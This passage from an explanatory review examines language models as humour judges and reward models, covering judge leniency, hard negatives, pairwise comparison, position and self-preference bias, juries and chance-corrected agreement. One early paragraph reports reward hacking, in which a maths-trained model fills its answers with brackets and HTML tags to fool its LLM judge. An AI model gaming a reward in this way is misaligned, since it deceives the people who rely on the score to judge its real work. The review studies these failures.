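Larson trained a model in three successive runs with the audience reward, along with rewards for staying on topic and not repeating itself. In the last run, the combined score rose from 0.65 to 0.74, but the humour part rose by only 0.009, short of the preset target of 0.015. In the first run, about two thirds of the gain came from 25 fewer conversations scoring zero. The number of conversations that broke simple rules against East Asian characters and text between asterisks also fell by 25. So the overall reward can improve for reasons largely unrelated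 to humour. The trained model didn't exploit the remaining laughter tricks, so a weakness in a reward doesn't always lead to hacking, at least within 200 training steps. No people rated how funny the conversations were before and after training.

Reward hacking is easier to demonstrate in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model on school-level maths problems, using scores from 1 to 5 given by a small language model that could see the correct answers. The scores climbed sharply, but the trained model's accuracy on test problems peaked early. It had started to fill its answers with brackets and HTML tags, which fooled the judge. Limiting how far the model could move from its starting point reduced the problem, as did gradient regularization. A humour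 judge has no correct answer to consult, so there is little reason to think it would be harder to fool.

*Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 blog post, describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with GPT-4.1's scores for its jokes as the reward. Commenters thought GPT-4.1 had poor taste, but the experiment was informal and their comments are only anecdotal evidence.

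*JokeEval* (Jain, 2025) proposes using a judge's explanations, instead of its scores, to improve jokes for virtual assistants. Its only example is a headline about Jennifer Lopez, Charlize Theron and ten other well-dressed stars. The system classified the headline as not funny, and the judge's explanation was that it had no explicit punchline. The revised version adds one, saying that the writer's "fashion-forward" potato sack "just missed the cut". The paper doesn't test whether people find revised jokes funnier.

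The judge in JokeEval, Mistral 7B, was also very poor at telling funny jokes from unfunny ones. Three prompts each gave an F1 score of exactly 33.3 per cent. A judge that gave every joke the same verdict would get this score if half the jokes were funny and the F1 was averaged over the two labels. Mistral may therefore have done this, though the paper doesn't give the counts that would confirm it or show which verdict it gave. Having Mistral judge each joke as five different personalities and combining the votes raised the score only to 36.8. A small classifier trained on about 400 human-labelled jokes scored 70.8. But another of Jain's trained classifiers had a precision of only 55 per cent on one outside collection of jokes and 36 per cent on another.

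### Rewards based on comparisons

HUMOR's main reward comes from a model that compares two memes with the same image, since people find it easier to compare memes that share a format. Li and colleagues trained this model on pairs in which one meme was usually a spoiled version of the other. In the easiest pairs, the spoiled version had unrelated text. In harder pairs, it had misplaced text, a duller caption, or only one or two changed words. Zero-shot judges tend to accept failed jokes like these.

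The reward model was tested on five images, each with 10 to 15 memes that people had also ranked. Training Keye-VL-8B raised its rank correlation with people's order (Kendall's tau) from between 0.05 and 0.29 to about 0.78. The same training worked much less well on two Qwen models, which scored between 0.07 and 0.56. The smaller Qwen model tended to prefer captions that named something visible, such as "coffee" for a panda holding a cup, so a meme generator trained on its preferences might learn to describe pictures.

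Reinforcement learning with HUMOR's rewards raised the average human rating for humour from 2.68 to 2.83 out of 5, while originality fell from 2.90 to 2.79. Both changes are small, and each person rated only three to five memes per system, so either could be due to chance. Earlier training on worked examples of how to build a meme had raised the humour rating more, from 2.39 to 2.68. The final reward also included scores for format and reasoning, so the comparisons may not account for all of the later gain.

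Ajayi and Mitra got no benefit from a similar step in HumorGen. They first trained a model on the ten jokes per prompt that Llama 3.3 had ranked highest, then trained copies of it further on Llama's preferences. In a tournament judged by Llama, the first model was rated 1128. A copy trained on pairs of high- and low-ranked jokes scored 1124, and one trained with an offline variant of GRPO scored 1071. They suggest that the model had already learned most of what it could from the jokes in the first round of training. Poor judging can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also judged the tournament, so a model that had simply learned Llama's preferences should have scored higher.

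## How can a humour judge be made more selective?

A developer can make a judge label fewer items funny by rewriting the prompt or raising a cut-off. That alone would help GPT-4.1 only a little, because it was poor at telling funny captions from unfunny ones. A good remedy also has to make the judge better at telling the two apart, and most published results don't separate this improvement from greater strictness.

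### Training on human labels

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B in two stages. First they gave it 5,054 captions with their pictures, 2,391 labelled funny and 2,663 not, and trained it to produce the right label. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the corrected version is

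W′ = W + (32/8) × BA

where B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows. The 8 and the 32 are settings that the researchers chose. If W had 2,500 rows and 2,500 columns, it would contain 6.25 million numbers, while B and A together would contain 40,000. This makes training cheap, and a small correction is also less able to memorise a few thousand captions.

In the second stage, they added a classification head, a small network that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a probability that the caption is funny. The system accepts a caption if this probability is at least 0.66.

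Precision rose from 0.523 to 0.636 after the first stage and to 0.670 after the second. The second gain could easily be chance, since the final figure comes from only 97 accepted captions. Precision alone also can't show whether Qwen became more sensitive. Depending on how many captions the untrained version accepted, its d′ could have been about 0.2 or about 1.2, compared with 0.88 after training. Training probably helped, because other untrained models separated the captions poorly.

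A probability has the advantage that a developer can change the cut-off without retraining the model. Suppose that showing a good caption brings a benefit G and showing a bad one does harm H. If p is the probability that a caption is funny, showing it is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)H, so the best cut-off is

H / (G + H)

A cut-off of 0.66 therefore suits someone for whom the harm from a bad caption is about twice the benefit from a good one, but Zhang and colleagues chose it to balance precision against the work of writing replacements.

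The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate, and Qwen's may be too high. Every accepted caption had a probability of at least 0.66. If those probabilities were accurate, clearly more than 66 per cent of the accepted captions should have been funny, unless most scored just above the cut-off. The actual share was 67 per cent, but the margin of error was about nine points.

The test was also easy for a trained model, because the training and test captions shared a pipeline and a labelling scheme. In addition, the paper doesn't state which captions the researchers used to choose the cut-off. Qwen could do well by learning what these volunteers liked about this style of caption, and might do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of joke, as Turgeman and colleagues' humour models did.

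A better test would use a third set of captions, not used for training or for choosing the cut-off, with different pictures and some jokes written by people. Labels are the main expense, since the full collection of 5,320 captions, with five votes each, required 26,600 judgements.

### Training on jokes with the humour removed

A classifier trained on jokes and ordinary news stories can tell them apart by topic or style. If each joke is instead paired with a nearly identical text that isn't funny, the classifier has to learn something closer to the joke itself. Machine-learning researchers call these unfunny texts hard negatives.

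Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Getting Serious about Humor* that language models are better at editing the humour out of a text than at writing jokes. They started from an online game in which players turned headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* into serious ones with as few changes as possible. For example, deleting "Delicious" from "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species" makes it sound like real news. The researchers gave GPT-4 and other models the same task, then asked American students to rate 100 headlines of each kind.

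| Headlines | Rated as real news | Slightly funny | Funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Onion*, unedited | 4% | 68% | 24% |
| Edited by players | 33% | 21% | 7% |
| Edited by GPT-4 | 49% | 21% | 3% |
| Real news | 81% | 2% | 0% |

GPT-4's edits passed for real news more often than the players' edits did, and were about as unfunny. They were also useful for training a classifier based on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The classifier reached 66 per cent accuracy when its unfunny training examples were real news headlines, 77 per cent with GPT-4's edits and 80 per cent with the players' edits. The players' edits had an advantage because the test headlines came from the same game.

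A second experiment, on tweets that mixed English and Hindi, shows that such training can have a drawback. Horvitz and colleagues had GPT-4 remove the humour from some tweets, then replaced part of a classifier's non-humorous training data with the edited tweets. The table shows how often the classifier then called three kinds of tweet humorous.

| Share of edited tweets in the non-humorous training data | Humorous tweets | Ordinary non-humorous tweets | Edited tweets |
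|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 43% | 77% |
| 25% | 78% | 45% | 66% |
| 50% | 68% | 44% | 42% |

Without hard negatives, the classifier accepted the edited tweets almost as often as the humorous ones. With a 50 per cent share of hard negatives, the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 3 to 26 percentage points, so the classifier had become better at telling the two apart, not just stricter. But it also missed more of the humorous tweets and was no better at rejecting ordinary ones.

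The same experiment included a small test of GPT-4 as a judge. Bilingual annotators found 20 of 125 edited tweets humorous. GPT-4 classified 69 of the 125 as still humorous, but the annotators agreed on only 18 of those, or 26 per cent. They agreed on 54 of the 56 tweets that GPT-4 classified as not humorous. A lenient judge can be useful for collecting unfunny examples because it rarely rejects anything that people find funny.

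However, a headline with its humour removed no longer attempts to be funny. A judge trained only on pairs of funny and serious headlines could therefore learn to detect attempts at humour, which zero-shot judges already do fairly well. For captions, better hard negatives are jokes that people have read and rejected, like the 2,809 unfunny captions in Zhang and colleagues' collection. Spoiled jokes, like the broken puns in PunBreak, fall between serious text and rejected jokes.

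### Asking for the reason

Requiring a judge to name the words behind a pun should make it less likely to approve a sentence that has none. Zangari and Marcuzzo compared a prompt that gave a definition and six examples with versions that also asked for the pun word and the word it evoked, such as "dragon" and "drag on". One version asked for the two meanings as well. On PunnyPattern, which contains sentences with familiar joke openings, asking for these details raised precision by 9.8 per cent. False positives fell for every model except Mistral.

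The detailed comparison leaves out two of the six openings, "Tom" and "When the", because they didn't consistently mislead the models, so the gain on ordinary sentences would probably be smaller. Recall also fell, so some of the improvement came from the models being stricter. On PunEval, the older and easier collection, GPT-4o's F1 score dropped from 92.8 to 87.3 when it had to name the words. Its precision was then 98 per cent, but it missed about one pun in five.

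Letting the models reason freely and at greater length before answering did not improve overall results on the two collections that paired puns with altered versions. The models can also invent a reason, as one did when it paired "wyvern" with "wizen". GPT-4o still accepted more than half of the broken puns.

This remedy suits puns because a missing word or meaning proves that the pun has failed. It is less promising for captions, because a model could correctly name the pun in "Working from bone" and still be wrong to call the caption funny.

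Including failed jokes in the prompt might work better. The three non-puns in Zangari and Marcuzzo's prompt were two proverbs and a *Star Trek* joke without wordplay, so none was a failed pun. The researchers suggest adding some but did not test this. For judging captions, a developer could include several captions that people had rejected, with the number of votes each received.

### Choosing between two jokes

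Suppose a judge has an impression J of each caption and adds the same amount of generosity, g, to all of them. It calls caption A funny if J(A) + g exceeds its threshold, so if g is large, nearly everything passes. When it compares A with B, it prefers A if

J(A) + g > J(B) + g

and g cancels. Leniency therefore has no effect on the choice. A difference in taste does not cancel, because it is part of J. If the judge overvalues surprise, a surprising but irrelevant punchline will beat a better joke. A preference for whichever caption comes first doesn't cancel either, though the judge can see each pair in both orders.

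Ajayi and Mitra adopted pairwise comparisons for their HumorRank leaderboard in April 2026, after several scoring methods had failed. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate four aspects of each joke from 1 to 5 and combined the ratings into a score out of 100. Of about 12,000 jokes, 88.5 per cent scored exactly 70. On a simpler scale from 1 to 20, 83 per cent of scores fell between 13 and 16. Their first comparison prompt wasn't much better. It encouraged long reasoning and produced ties about 62 per cent of the time. They then told the judge to trust its first impression and to call a tie only when two jokes were really equal.

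The researchers rejected four other judges, partly because they seemed to favour their own jokes. The table compares how often each one won when it judged itself, on five or ten headlines, with how often it won when Llama was the judge, on 300 headlines.

| Model | Wins when judging itself | Wins when Llama judged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT OSS 120B | about 75% | 49.8% |
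| Qwen 3 32B | about 57.5% | 45.0% |

Gemini and GPT OSS seem to have favoured their own jokes. GPT-5's result is not evidence that it did the same, because Llama preferred GPT-5's jokes almost as often as GPT-5 did.

To check Llama, three people compared 90 pairs of jokes. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.416 among the people and 0.432 with Llama added, and Ajayi and Mitra take this as support for their judge. But they recorded each vote as the name of the winning model, which makes alpha misleading. Two people who guess will agree on half of the pairs. If nine models win about equally often, the formula expects them to agree only a ninth of the time, so guessing would give an alpha of

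1 − (1/2) / (8/9) ≈ 0.44

The figure would be somewhat lower if a few models won most of the pairs. The published alphas are therefore close to what guessing could produce, so they don't show that either Llama or the people agreed beyond chance.

The similar check in HumorGen is no more convincing. Ajayi and Mitra report that Llama matched the human consensus on 58.3 per cent of pairs, but matched individual votes only 52.4 per cent of the time. All three people agreed on only 31.7 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing without ties. With so little agreement among people, even an excellent judge could not have scored much higher. The check also compared good jokes with each other, which is a poor test of a judge whose main fault is accepting bad ones.

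### Choosing from ten cards

*Cards Against LLMs*, also from April 2026, is a much larger test. It used 4,947 rounds of an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which a player completes a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each judged every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

The five models picked the player's card between 13 and 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random choices. A simple rule that ignored the sentence and picked whichever card people chose most often in general matched the player 19.1 per cent of the time. Even a program trained on the players' choices reached only 19.8 per cent. Each round had one player, so we don't know how often a second player would have agreed with the first. The models may be closer to the highest achievable score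 than their results suggest, but records of human choices still predicted the player's card better than any of the models did.

All five models had a position bias. DeepSeek picked the third card too often and Grok the last, while Claude mildly favoured the early ones. When the cards were shown in two different orders, a model chose the same card both times in only 49.5 to 63.3 per cent of cases. A developer can easily test a pair in both orders, but a list of ten cards has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the developer can only shuffle it several times and count how often each card is chosen.

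The models also preferred certain subjects. Cards with bodily humour made up 31 to 40 per cent of every model's choices except GPT's, compared with 21 per cent of the players' choices. Comparisons can't remove this kind of difference in taste. A statistical model given only the position and topic of each card, and not the sentence the card was supposed to complete, could predict 36 per cent of Grok's choices.

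### Adding more judges

Depending on the pair, two of these models chose the same card 21 to 45 per cent of the time, more often than any of them matched the player. This agreement may come partly from shared taste and partly from shared errors. Either way, a vote among the models would mostly repeat their shared preferences.

Voting works well when judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a formula that allows for correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.7, the majority would be right only 71 per cent of the time.

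The correlations they measured were about that high or higher. They took several votes from the same model on LLMBar, a test of judging which of two answers follows an instruction better. The errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 0.463 with one vote and 0.482 with five. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. None of the tasks involved humour, but GPT-4 and Gemini similarly agreed much more with each other than with people on the Croatian tweets.

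A majority vote has another problem when all the judges are lenient. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude rarely reject anything, and at least two of them would have to reject an unfunny caption to exclude it. If they had voted on the 266 captions, with independent errors at the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, the majority would have accepted about 98 per cent of the unfunny ones. Its precision would have been 0.456, slightly below that of each model alone.

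Requiring all three models to say yes would raise precision to about 0.50 if their errors were independent, and less if they shared errors. Jain and colleagues' minority veto, which let four of 14 judges reject an item, used the same principle. A minority veto works better than a majority vote when judges are lenient, but choosing the number of rejections still requires human labels.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated a much stronger one, accuracy rose by about 0.3 between the first round and the final decision. But the software counted any unreadable reply in the first round as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened, so the measured starting accuracy may have been too low. A developer who already has the stronger judge could also use it alone.

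### Checking a judge before using it

The check should start with jokes from the source the judge will work on, including many that people have rejected, because a judge can do well on one task and badly on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, and Llama 3.3 70B, the judge behind HumorRank, ranked fifth on one general benchmark and twentieth on another. About 300 jokes, half of them unfunny, would give a margin of error of roughly six percentage points for a false positive rate like GPT-4.1's. Adding a few serious texts would show whether the judge accepts everything or only texts that look like jokes. If the developer uses some of the labelled jokes to choose a prompt or cut-off, the final check needs different ones.

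The developer should then report all four counts from the confusion matrix, along with the base rate, so that others can work out how the judge would do on a different mix of jokes.

The next step is to correct for chance. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of verdicts that match the human labels and pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often the judge and the people each say "funny". GPT-4.1 matched 50.4 per cent of the caption labels. It said "funny" 88 per cent of the time and the labels did so 45 per cent of the time, so chance alone would produce 46.3 per cent, and κ is 0.08. It is 0.05 for Gemini, 0.03 for Claude and 0.33 for the trained Qwen model.

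Norman and colleagues found that plain agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the agreement figures leave out pairs that people rated as ties. If kappa includes those pairs, the two measures cover different items. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about 10 points.

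Repeating the test can't replace comparison with human labels. A judge that calls every joke funny would be perfectly consistent. In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time, but both strongly favoured answers in one position. When a judge compares pairs, a developer can check for this bias by reversing every pair and counting how many verdicts change. Reversal changed 14.7 per cent of verdicts for MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better judges that Yang and colleagues tested.

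Finally, the developer needs to know how well people agree with one another on the same jokes. A fair method is to leave out one annotator, make a label from the others' votes, and calculate kappa against that label for both the missing annotator and the judge. Yang and colleagues compared judges with people this way on two general tasks. On one, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 and people had 0.92. On the other, the judge's kappa was lower, at 0.62, but this was a better result relative to people, who had 0.56.

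The positive rates need the same comparison, because a difference in leniency may not show up in kappa, as happened with the Croatian tweets. Zhang and colleagues have the individual votes needed to do this for the captions but published only the combined labels. Without those votes, we can't tell whether the trained Qwen model's 0.33 is poor or about as good as another volunteer's score would be.
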